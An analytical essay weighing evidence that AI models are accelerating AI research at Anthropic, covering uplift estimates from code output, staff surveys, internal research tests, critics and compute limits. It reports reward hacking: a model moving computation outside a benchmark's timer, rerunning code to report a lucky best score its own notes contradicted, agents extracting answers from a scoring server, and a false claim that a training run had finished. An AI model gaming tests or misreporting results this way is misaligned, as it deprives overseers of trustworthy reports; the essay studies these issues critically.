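With M set to 8 and values chosen for β and σ, only g and U are unknown. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, so β = 0.5, and σ = 2. The first equation becomes U = (g + 1)/2 and the second becomes g² = 8U, so g² = 4g + 4, which makes g about 4.8 and U about 2.9. Under these assumptions, Claude makes coding nearly five times as fast, researchers respond by coding for more of the day, and the overall effect is the same as if they did everything 2.9 times as fast.

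At σ = 1 the first formula would divide by zero, but as σ approaches 1 the result approaches M^β. With β = 0.5 that is the square root of 8, or 2.83. Kwa's results for a range of σ are:

| σ | Coding speedup (g) | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift (U) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

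Uplift hardly changes with how easily code can replace other work. If code is of little use without other work, sensible researchers will have moved hours from coding to that other work, so they can only be producing eight times as much code if Claude has made coding enormously faster. If code easily replaces other work, they will be coding nearly all day, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce the same eightfold rise. The two effects almost cancel out, partly by luck, because they cancel best when total code has risen about 7.4 times and Anthropic's figure is close to that.

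The result depends much more on β, the share of researchers' time that coding took before AI. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. Near σ = 1, uplift is 8^β, which is about 4.3 if coding took 70% of researchers' time, 2 if it took a third, and about 1.5 if it took a fifth. So Kwa's statement that all his models give an uplift above 2 holds only if coding took more than a third of their time. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how its researchers divided their time before Claude and how they divide it now.

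### What could bring the estimate down

AI probably speeds up a throwaway chart more than it speeds up code for an expensive training run. Kwa therefore assumes that high-stakes code gets a third of the speedup of low-stakes code on a logarithmic scale, so a 27-fold speedup on low-stakes code would mean a threefold speedup on high-stakes code. This assumption lowers uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the code is low-stakes.

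Claude may also use more lines to do the same job. In an early 2025 experiment, METR randomly decided which tasks open-source developers could use AI for. The ten who completed tasks of both kinds wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code has grown wordier by the same factor, the real rise in code is about 4.4 times, and Kwa's uplift estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains most of the rise. Claude was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and newer models don't seem much wordier.

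A harder problem for Kwa is that researchers may not divide their time sensibly. Writing code with AI is easy and often fun. Kwa says that METR staff now produce a lot of code they would never have written by hand, for example to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or to redo all of a project's statistics to check one result. In his formulas, he infers how valuable code is from how much of it researchers choose to write. If they write it for reasons other than its value, the formulas overestimate the uplift.

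Kwa's colleague Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single number. Rush suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. The real rise would then be about 2.5-fold, "and then the argument falls apart", according to Rush. Putting 2.5 into Kwa's simplest formula, with β still at 0.5, gives an uplift of about 1.6.

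Other adjustments would raise the estimate. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work even 1.3 times as fast, the basic figure would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Output per engineer was also growing so quickly that it may have passed ten times the baseline by the end of June. Overall, Kwa thinks uplift from coding agents is probably above 2 and considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate.

Rush's doubts are hard to dismiss while nobody outside Anthropic knows how wordy Claude's code is or how much of it matters. Anthropic could easily test the wordiness by having a model delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code, without changing what the code does, and seeing which sample shrinks more.

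### What staff say about themselves

In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from across its research teams on how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on projects they would have been working on regardless. The median answer was about four times as much. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was "somewhat lower", because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

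The poll was much larger than the 16-person survey behind the February Risk Report, but it was still unclear what "four times" meant. When the figure first appeared, in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* set out several possible meanings. One is that AI helps Anthropic as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including thinking and sitting in meetings. Kwa later tried to estimate this quantity. Another is that AI helps as much as having four times as many staff, which would help much less. A third is only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, although people would have skipped many of them if they'd had to do them by hand.

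Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's staff were effectively four times as fast at everything. Its own low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and it believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4. If it became convinced that 4 was right, it would shorten its median forecast for automated coding from four years away to about 1.3 years. Outsiders can't check Redwood's guess any more easily than Anthropic's poll.

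METR ran a more detailed survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and published it in May. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI and how much more value they were creating with it. The median answer was three times for speed and, across three versions of the value question, between 1.4 and 2 times for value.

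METR expected a gap like this because people using AI take on quick jobs they would otherwise have skipped. It suspects that Anthropic's staff were also thinking of speed when they answered, even though Anthropic tried to rule out extra projects. If they overstated the gain in value by the same proportion, their fourfold estimate falls to between 1.9 and 2.7 times. This rough range includes Kwa's central estimate.

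The value answers may themselves be too high. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with the tools, which is less of a factor at Anthropic now, but the experiment still shows how badly people can judge their own speed. METR's own employees, who know that result well, gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the May survey. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

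The May survey also has weaknesses. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR found many of the other respondents through its staff's professional networks. METR recommends that AI companies ask managers about value, not just individual employees about speed.

A new experiment would be better than any survey, but METR can no longer easily run one because so many developers are unwilling to work without AI. In February METR (2026) proposed shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, along with more careful questionnaires and more use of existing records.

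### From uplift to overall progress

A company whose researchers work four times as fast does not necessarily improve its models four times as fast. Testing ideas at scale takes computing power, and AI doesn't create more of that just by writing code. Anthropic made this argument about its own survey in the April system card for Mythos Preview, though it took the survey seriously and found it consistent with its experience of the model. It estimated that the uplift it observed made overall progress less than twice as fast. Doubling the pace of progress would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe", or around forty times.

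Redwood Research found this hard to believe. Its rough formula for the speed of AI research is

research speed = (uplift)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45.

With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 4 makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to such research and the remaining third to larger training runs, which uplift doesn't affect. Overall progress is therefore about 1.75 times as fast (two-thirds of 2.15, plus one-third). Doubling the speed of overall progress would take an uplift of about 5.3, and an uplift of 40 would make it more than five times as fast.

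Redwood Research says its exponents are uncertain and considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 for uplift somewhat plausible. But even at 0.3, an uplift of about 21 would double progress, which is roughly half the uplift Anthropic said was needed. Anthropic has not published its calculation, but its statement seems to imply that uplift matters very little. If the relationship is a simple power law in which forty times the uplift gives twice the progress, an uplift of 4 gives only about 1.3 times the progress. That would be close to Amodei's guess on a podcast in February that coding models were giving a total speedup of 15% to 20%. Redwood Research suggests another explanation, which is that Anthropic thinks the survey mostly records people's impressions. In that case, "forty times" refers to a survey answer rather than the actual uplift.

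Anthropic gave a further reason for caution in the system card. Soon after staff began using Mythos Preview, some credited it with major research contributions. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than first thought. In some cases, Claude had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified.

An eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with AI progress well under twice as fast. Redwood Research's formula converts Kwa's estimate of 2.5 into progress about 1.4 times as fast, and Redwood's own guess of 1.55 into about 1.2 times. These multiples compare Anthropic with a company that has the same computing power but no AI assistance. A gain of 20% to 40% from AI would still be large by the standards of most industries, and it would probably grow as the models improved.

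### What the figures establish about acceleration

METR's tentative estimates from its autumn visit to Anthropic allow a rough comparison. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the extra speed, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old pace, so AI would have multiplied it by about 1.7. That is higher than the estimates based on code, but Anthropic had better models by then than in the spring. The two results are reasonably consistent, though neither confirms the other.

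However, code output and progress did not rise together throughout this period. Anthropic reported in the April system card that its models' scores were rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on when it took the change to have begun. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research. A chart showing more code and better models over the same months would therefore suggest a closer connection than there was.

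The code figures show that Claude took over most of the coding at Anthropic in little more than a year. They make it likely that the company's researchers get more done than they would without AI, perhaps 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. They are weak evidence of how much faster the models are improving, and they don't show that the models are improving themselves. The skeptics would have been right to find the June paper inadequate if it had contained nothing else about acceleration.

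Anthropic has since added a measure less tied to code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported in September that the company had published the 26% figure alongside three measurements of the pace of AI development. A share of the work is as hard to convert into speed as a share of the code, because the 26% could be the work that matters most or the work people were happiest to hand over.

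## The tests of Claude as a researcher

Research also requires deciding which experiments to run, running them and interpreting the results, and a count of merged code doesn't measure how well Claude does any of this. Favaro and Clark report four internal tests of this kind of work. They disclosed many of the weaknesses that critics later pointed out, but some of the more serious ones appear only in the technical documents behind the paper.

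### Open-ended coding problems

Anthropic sorts its staff's sessions with Claude Code into four levels of difficulty, from trivial to open-ended. An open-ended problem has no clear specification, and the engineer doesn't know what the answer will look like. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of open-ended problems in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tried one setting at a time until it isolated an obscure debugging flag, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally have taken two to three days. That is impressive, but Claude could tell when it had solved the problem because the jobs stopped crashing, and a lot of research gives no such signal.

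The Claude model that judges these sessions counts a session as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Anthropic says this in a note under the chart and warns that changes in workload can affect the success rate in the short term.

The workload problem may be bigger than that note suggests, because staff bring a different set of problems every month. If engineers learned which vague problems Claude handles well and kept the others for themselves, the success rate would rise even if Claude had not improved. If they started giving it harder problems, the rate would understate its improvement. Anthropic could separate changes in the problems from changes in Claude by running each new model on a fixed set of old problems.

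Fewer corrections can also mean that staff are checking less carefully. In the April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a session in which a user asked the model for a tutorial on speeding up code on a particular kind of chip. The user caught four factual errors, asked twice for a fact-check and still found mistakes, including a function that Claude had invented. Claude also reported that a training run had finished, because it had mistaken the run's target for its progress. A judge would presumably mark this session as a failure, but might have counted it as a success if the user had trusted the tutorial.

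Favaro and Clark don't report how many sessions the 76% covers or how often the judge agreed with the engineer in the session. Anthropic could easily ask its engineers to grade a sample of sessions.

### Making training code faster

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, which must still pass the original correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.5 later reached 16.5 times, Opus 4.6 reached 34 times, and Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. Favaro and Clark conclude that Claude has become "superhuman" at this part of research.

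They warn in a footnote that none of this is a real-world training speedup, because the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved. If a program wastes 98% of its running time, removing the waste makes it 50 times as fast, even if the fixes are ordinary. Code that experts have spent years tuning contains much less waste, so the same skill might make it only a few percent faster.

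The test is also far smaller than the training of a leading model. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4 describes the task as optimizing the training of a small language model using only CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. Companies train their leading models on large clusters of specialized chips, where the bottlenecks are different. A 52-fold speedup would cut a three-month training run to less than two days, and Anthropic reports no such result.

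In May 2025, though, Anthropic wrote that the task "directly measures potential for accelerating language model training pipelines". The footnote in the June 2026 paper describes the task more accurately.

Favaro and Clark suggest that readers compare the models with one another and with the skilled human instead. The comparison between models shows that Claude got much better at this kind of task within a year. It is good evidence because every model starts from the same code and the result is timed rather than graded by another model.

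The human comparison is harder to interpret. The fourfold figure comes from an expert's reference solution, and Anthropic doesn't say how far a person would get in a week. In another optimization task from the same set, Anthropic treats a fourfold speedup as equivalent to one hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup as eight hours and a 300-fold speedup as forty. Speedup there isn't proportional to hours of work, so Claude's 52-fold result doesn't show that it did 13 times as much work as the expert.

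Anthropic had stopped relying on this set of tasks two months before the June paper. It had used them to rule out models that probably lacked abilities needed to accelerate AI research, but passing didn't show that a model had all of those abilities. Once models were passing almost everything, Anthropic published the scores only for comparison and did not use them to decide whether Mythos Preview had reached Anthropic's threshold for automated research. It relied mainly on daily experience with the model, which did "not seem close" to being able to replace its research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. This doesn't contradict the June paper, but Favaro and Clark could usefully have mentioned it beside the word "superhuman".

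Mythos Preview also cheated by moving the real computation into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program, so the timer measured only how long it took to look up the answer. Anthropic excluded the attempts it flagged as invalid, and people checked the top-scoring attempts by hand.

In a separate optimization job for a user, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as a new best, although its notes listed a stable median of about 7.58. That 1.4% gain is trivial compared with a 52-fold speedup, but it is a reason to have a person check the scores.

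### Whether a weak model can supervise a strong one

The most ambitious test concerned a problem in AI safety. If AI models become more capable than people, people will have to supervise work they can't fully check. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The strong model may just copy its teacher's mistakes, or the flawed lessons may still bring out abilities it already had.

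Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models, one about eight times the size of the other. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They scored each teaching method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered three-quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75.

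Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each could propose ideas, train models and send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The agents shared findings through a forum and could copy one another's code. After five days and a combined 800 hours they reached a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days on the problem and reached 0.23.

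According to Wen and colleagues, the two human researchers were tuning four methods from earlier papers, a detail Favaro and Clark leave out. The agents were free to invent new methods. The human result of 0.23 therefore shows how well existing methods work after careful tuning, and two people with the agents' freedom might have done much better. The agents also had more time. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total.

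The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked, which let them learn from the test. Some tried many random starting points, kept the luckiest and trained the next generation of models from it. Others found the correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score went up. In math tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says the company detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

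Cheating probably doesn't explain most of the result. Wen and colleagues applied the best method to new datasets, changing only its settings, and it scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still about double the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made coding worse.

#### Use on a production model

Favaro and Clark write that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models". When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's real training systems, the score rose by only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected they hadn't drawn out the larger model's abilities properly, because they had tried only one simple way of asking it to compare answers.

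It is also unclear which method they tried. Anthropic calls it the agents' "most effective method", and Clark (2026) repeats this in his newsletter, *Import AI 454*. But Wen and colleagues identify it as a method that scored 0.78 in the original experiment. So the method behind the 97% figure may never have been tried on a production model. This makes the failure weaker evidence against the agents than it first appears, but there is still no evidence that their best method is useful in practice.

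#### What the humans contributed

People chose the problem and the scoring and also set the research directions, as Favaro and Clark acknowledge. In April, Clark had written that "many caveats apply" and that the real question was when machines could effectively propose research directions themselves.

People gave each agent a short, vague direction, such as a suggestion to combine two families of methods. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still nearly tripled the human score, according to Anthropic, which puts them below 0.7. The directions therefore added roughly 0.3 to the final score of 0.97. Wen and colleagues also tried having Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, which worked much worse, partly because the ideas clustered around a few approaches. People also built the datasets and removed patterns that the agents could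 have exploited.

In June, Favaro and Clark called this an "open-ended research project". It was open-ended in that the agents could try any method, but a server gave them an exact score for each one. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that it picked the problem because this scoring made it "unusually well-suited to automation", and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat.

Anthropic also argues that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste, since agents that run many small experiments could eventually find what a researcher with good taste would have tried first. That seems plausible when an experiment takes less than two hours on small models, but it is much less plausible when one experiment occupies a large cluster for weeks.

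#### The August follow-up

A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), dealt with several of these weaknesses. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and flattery of the user. The agents never saw the test questions. Their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the behavior. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents didn't know about and models up to 4.7 times as large.

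The human baseline was better too. Twenty-eight researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after about six hours. But the researchers couldn't see how their ideas performed and revise them, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each behavior. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result more as evidence for a division of labor than as a direct comparison. They propose that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

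Agents that began with a human researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own, which is evidence against the view that Claude needs people to direct it. In the April study, such hints had helped a lot, mainly by keeping the agents from all doing the same thing.

Chen and colleagues also made an early attempt on a production model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples, which brought it close to the released version's scores on the ten behaviors. This is more encouraging than the Sonnet 4 trial, but it covers only those ten behaviors, not the model's alignment in general. Anthropic adds that the evaluations are only proxies for real-world misalignment, and that it didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

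### Choosing the next step

The remaining test comes closest to measuring research taste. Anthropic looked at real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate open-ended questions, such as why a model had scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a point where the researcher made a choice that sent the work off course for a while. It then gave several Claude models the record of the session before that choice and had each one propose the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice.

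There were 129 such moments. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the human choice in 51% of them, and Mythos Preview did in 64%. With so few moments, sampling error alone is about eight points in either direction, so the true figure for Mythos Preview could plausibly be from 56% to 72%.

Favaro and Clark disclose the test's main limitation: they deliberately chose moments when the human could have done better, so it isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgment. They present it as a way to compare models with each other. In a footnote, they report running the same test on 127 moments when the human's next move was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

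These two figures allow a rough estimate of when Claude would choose better than a researcher overall. Let p be the share of a researcher's choices that are flawed. Claude then has the better suggestion in

0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.20 + 0.44p

of all cases. This exceeds one half only when p is greater than 0.30/0.44, or about 68%. Researchers would have to be going wrong at more than two-thirds of their decisions before Claude's choice was usually the better one. If they go wrong half the time, Claude wins 42% of the comparisons, and if they go wrong a quarter of the time, it wins 31%.

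The estimate has its own problems. The footnote gives a single figure of about 20% for "the models", so Mythos Preview may have done somewhat better. Anthropic didn't test the many real decisions that are neither clearly flawed nor clearly strong. The calculation also counts a suggestion that saves ten minutes the same as one that saves a week.

But a researcher who can recognize a better idea on seeing it could take Claude's advice when they were going wrong and ignore it otherwise. Claude could then be quite useful even if the researcher seldom went wrong. The test is therefore much better evidence that Claude can advise a researcher than that it could replace one, as full recursive self-improvement would require.

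#### The problem of hindsight

The judge knew how each session had ended. When the human had taken a detour, the judge could see that the human's choice had gone badly, but nobody had tried the model's suggestion, so almost any sensible alternative would have had an advantage. When the human's move was strong, the judge could see that it had worked, which gave the human the advantage.

Favaro and Clark offer the 127 strong moments as a check on bias in the judge. These do show that the judge doesn't simply prefer whatever Claude writes, but they don't rule out a judge that mostly rewards the choice with the better-known outcome. That bias would raise the 64% for the flawed moments and lower the 20% for the strong ones, so the real break-even point could be above or below 68%. Anthropic would need to carry out a sample of the models' suggestions to find out.

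The researchers were already working with Claude when they made their own choices, so some of the detours may have begun with its advice.

#### Other evidence about Claude's judgment

The April system card contains more direct evidence. An outside partner gave Mythos Preview a machine-learning problem whose solution nobody had published. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The partner estimated that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find and test those four.

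Mythos Preview didn't complete the whole task. Anthropic reports that this was partly because it had little time and partly because it was poor at judging its own ideas, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The partner also thought the task might be unusually easy to automate, since it was well defined and gave fast feedback.

Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about the model's strengths and limits. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it could after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it asked people to clarify their answers. The weaknesses that respondents reported included the model's taste and its ability to check its own work and manage vague, week-long tasks.

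### What critics added

Much of the outside comment on these tests repeats what Favaro and Clark had already disclosed. Tom's Hardware points out that the 129 moments were not a like-for-like comparison. Ojha, in *The Capitalist's Conscience*, notes that Anthropic picked the moments, that the test was narrow and that the judge was a Claude model, but still thinks the result matters.

The commentator FleetingBits made the more useful complaint that the data are hard to interpret without more information. Missing details about the coding sessions include how many there were and whether the same Claude model judged them all. If Anthropic replaced the judge with a newer model during those six months, some of the 50-point rise could come from a change in grading. For the choice of next steps, readers would need to know how Anthropic found the 129 detours and whether human experts agreed with the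 judge. Without a comparison with human experts, using Claude to grade Claude is a serious weakness in both tests.

Tom's Hardware complained that nobody had independently audited the figures. This is true of all four tests, but outsiders could check the weak-to-strong study, because Anthropic published its code and datasets and the models it used are small and freely available. A skeptic could rerun the experiment and give the human researchers the same freedom to invent methods that the agents had.

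## Whether faster coding leads to self-improvement

Several critics accept that Claude writes most of Anthropic's code but argue that a company can produce software much faster without getting any closer to an AI system that builds its own successor. They think such a system would need new ideas, and that Favaro and Clark showed only that Claude has become a better tool.

### A better tool

In *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog*, Marcus called the June paper something of a "bait and switch". He wrote that Anthropic had raised the fear of losing control but had shown only faster coding, "entirely under human control". He still thought Anthropic's argument for slowing down AI research deserved consideration.

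Marcus mainly argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do anything a person can, is harder to reach than recursive self-improvement and will require new ideas. But he uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean AI that people can use as a coding tool, which he says already exists. Favaro and Clark mean a system that needs no human direction, so his comparison is little help in judging how hard that system would be to build. Such a system might not require AGI, because a model that was excellent at AI research and bad at everything else could still build a better model.

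Marcus is right about the evidence, though, because the internal figures in the June paper all come from work in which people chose the goal. The charge of a "switch" is less fair, because Favaro and Clark say plainly that recursive self-improvement hasn't happened.

Giansiracusa was milder, telling Scientific American that more AI-written code suggests the technology is helpful, not "a great leap". He expected progress to continue and left open whether it would speed up. His view is compatible with the future Favaro and Clark think most likely, in which AI does most of the work and people still direct it.

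The technology site Techzine looked at where past improvements came from. It lists four:

- letting a model look up documents before it answers
- the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to other software
- harnesses, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps
- letting a model reason for longer before it answers

People came up with all of these, and Techzine says there is no evidence of today's models "iterating upon themselves".

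The computer scientist Cal Newport argues more broadly that superintelligence, if possible at all, is "many, many key technical innovations away". His essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, was published later in 2026 and responds to warnings by Anthropic employees, not to the June paper. In his view, AI companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will program better versions of themselves, an idea that futurists have promoted since the 1960s. Newport doesn't name the missing innovations in the essay, so it is hard to tell whether any have since been made.

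Techzine's claim has become harder to defend since June. In July, OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. In Anthropic's August study, a Claude agent retrained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Both companies had models do some of the work of improving other models, though neither let a model decide what its successor should be.

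### How much progress depends on new ideas

Favaro and Clark's main reply is that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. They cite Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and think AI is automating the perspiration. In their view, large-scale research progress is "mostly a function of tools and resources".

Techzine objects that important ideas arrive all the time. Its four examples are smaller than the Transformer but much bigger than fixing a problem in the last training run. If progress needs a steady supply of ideas of that size, Favaro and Clark have understated how much is left for people to do, because they count only the ideas that arrive years apart.

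Their reply also supports one of their scenarios much better than the other. If most progress is incremental, AI can speed it up a lot while people supply the remaining ideas. But a system that builds its successor without people has to supply those ideas itself. Here Favaro and Clark rely on the possibility that research taste will improve as other skills have, such as explaining jokes or solving linguistic riddles. But they chose those examples after models had learned them. A fairer test would list skills that models lacked in, say, 2023 and count how many they still lack.

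Researchers expected this division before the current models existed. Those interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) said engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Most also predicted that AI research would speed up significantly once models could solve the engineering tests of the time.

### Amdahl's law

If AI makes half of a 100-hour job ten times as fast and doesn't change the other half, the two halves take 5 hours and 50 hours. The whole job then takes 55 hours, which is only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI finished its half instantly, the job would still take 50 hours, so it can never be more than twice as fast.

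This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computing. If AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor of s, then

overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Favaro and Clark apply the law to their own company. Besides the backlog in code review, they report that staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than Anthropic can pursue.

Skeptics use the same law to argue that the acceleration will be modest. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write that if many hard bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speedup of the parts AI can do would have only a small effect overall. The size of the effect depends on how much of the work AI can't speed up. A hundredfold speedup of half the work makes the whole 1.98 times as fast, while the same speedup of 95% of the work makes it almost 17 times as fast.

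Favaro and Clark are closer to the second case. They describe setting the direction as a "single-digit fraction" of the work but give no data. If people keep 5% of the work, the limit is a 20-fold speedup, and at 9% it is about 11-fold. Checking what the models produce could easily take more time than choosing what they should do, which would lower the limit.

Kwa's formula for uplift becomes Amdahl's law when σ is zero, meaning that extra code can't replace any other kind of work. In that case, total code rises only as much as uplift does. The eightfold rise in Anthropic's code would then be possible only if coding took at least seven-eighths of researchers' time before AI, which seems far too high. So either code can partly replace other work, which would make Amdahl's law too pessimistic here, or a lot of the new code isn't needed, which would make the eightfold figure less impressive.

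Applying the law properly requires a list of the tasks in AI research, the time each takes and how much AI speeds it up. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has made a start by listing more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgment, and it invites corrections.

### How much of the progress AI has caused

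Tom's Hardware complained in June that Anthropic hadn't distinguished gains due to AI improving AI from gains due to more computing power, more data and human research. This was a serious gap because, if larger training runs explained nearly all the improvement in Claude, Anthropic's engineers could have been eight times as productive without contributing much to that improvement.

METR's November assessment comes closest to filling the gap, with its tentative guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR reached this figure by judgment, based partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Estimates of the acceleration also depend on which models are counted. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at publicly released models can still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace has otherwise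 stayed the same. Including Anthropic's recent internal models makes this much harder to argue and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

Some informed people had expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial speedup.

Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

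All this is evidence of a feedback loop in which better models help people make the next models sooner. Giansiracusa's "maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't" was reasonable in June but looks too cautious now. People are still part of the loop, though, and whether it could run without them is a separate question.

### Whether computing power would stall the loop

Having ten times as many ideas is not ten times as valuable if a company only has enough chips to test the same number as before. Matthew Barnett, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, made this objection soon after the June paper came out. DeepLearning.AI's *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes him as saying that "data and compute bottlenecks" are an obstacle.

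The most developed version of this dispute is between Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, and Epoch AI. Davidson argues, in a passage Tom's Hardware quotes, that a lack of computing power might not "slow down a software intelligence explosion until its late stages". A software intelligence explosion is a self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress that comes from better methods, without more chips. Epoch AI replies that if research labor and computing power are complements, meaning each is of little use without the other, the acceleration stalls when computing power runs out.

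How much faster coding speeds up research depends heavily on whether labor can replace computing power, as two simple formulas show. Redwood Research's formula assumes that it partly can, so with a fixed supply of chips, research speed is uplift to the power of 0.55. The other formula is Amdahl's law, with half of the research process spent waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up.

| Uplift | Research speed if labor can partly replace computing power | Research speed if half the process is waiting |
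| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 12.6 | 2.0 |

The two formulas give similar answers at an uplift of about 2.5, which Kwa estimates for Anthropic, but differ by a factor of six at an uplift of 100. So even good measurements of today's speedup might not show whether a fully automated lab would accelerate sharply or level off.

After METR's assessment, Davidson examined each link in the loop in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). He writes that better models now add much more research labor than he had thought. He also thinks a twofold speedup rules out a view he attributes to some economists, that limited computing power would hold back progress from the start. But he has changed his view only slightly on whether it will do so later, which he always considered the more plausible objection. He adds that some methods may work only at larger scales,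 so researchers couldn't discover them without bigger training runs. He concludes that whether the loop would keep accelerating "still could go either way".

This seems about right, though even his argument against the economists needs some care. If METR's guesses are correct, AI has multiplied the pace of progress by about 1.7, which is below the ceiling of 2 in the right-hand column. Anthropic's computing power was also still growing. Davidson asks what would happen if it were fixed, and nobody has observed that.

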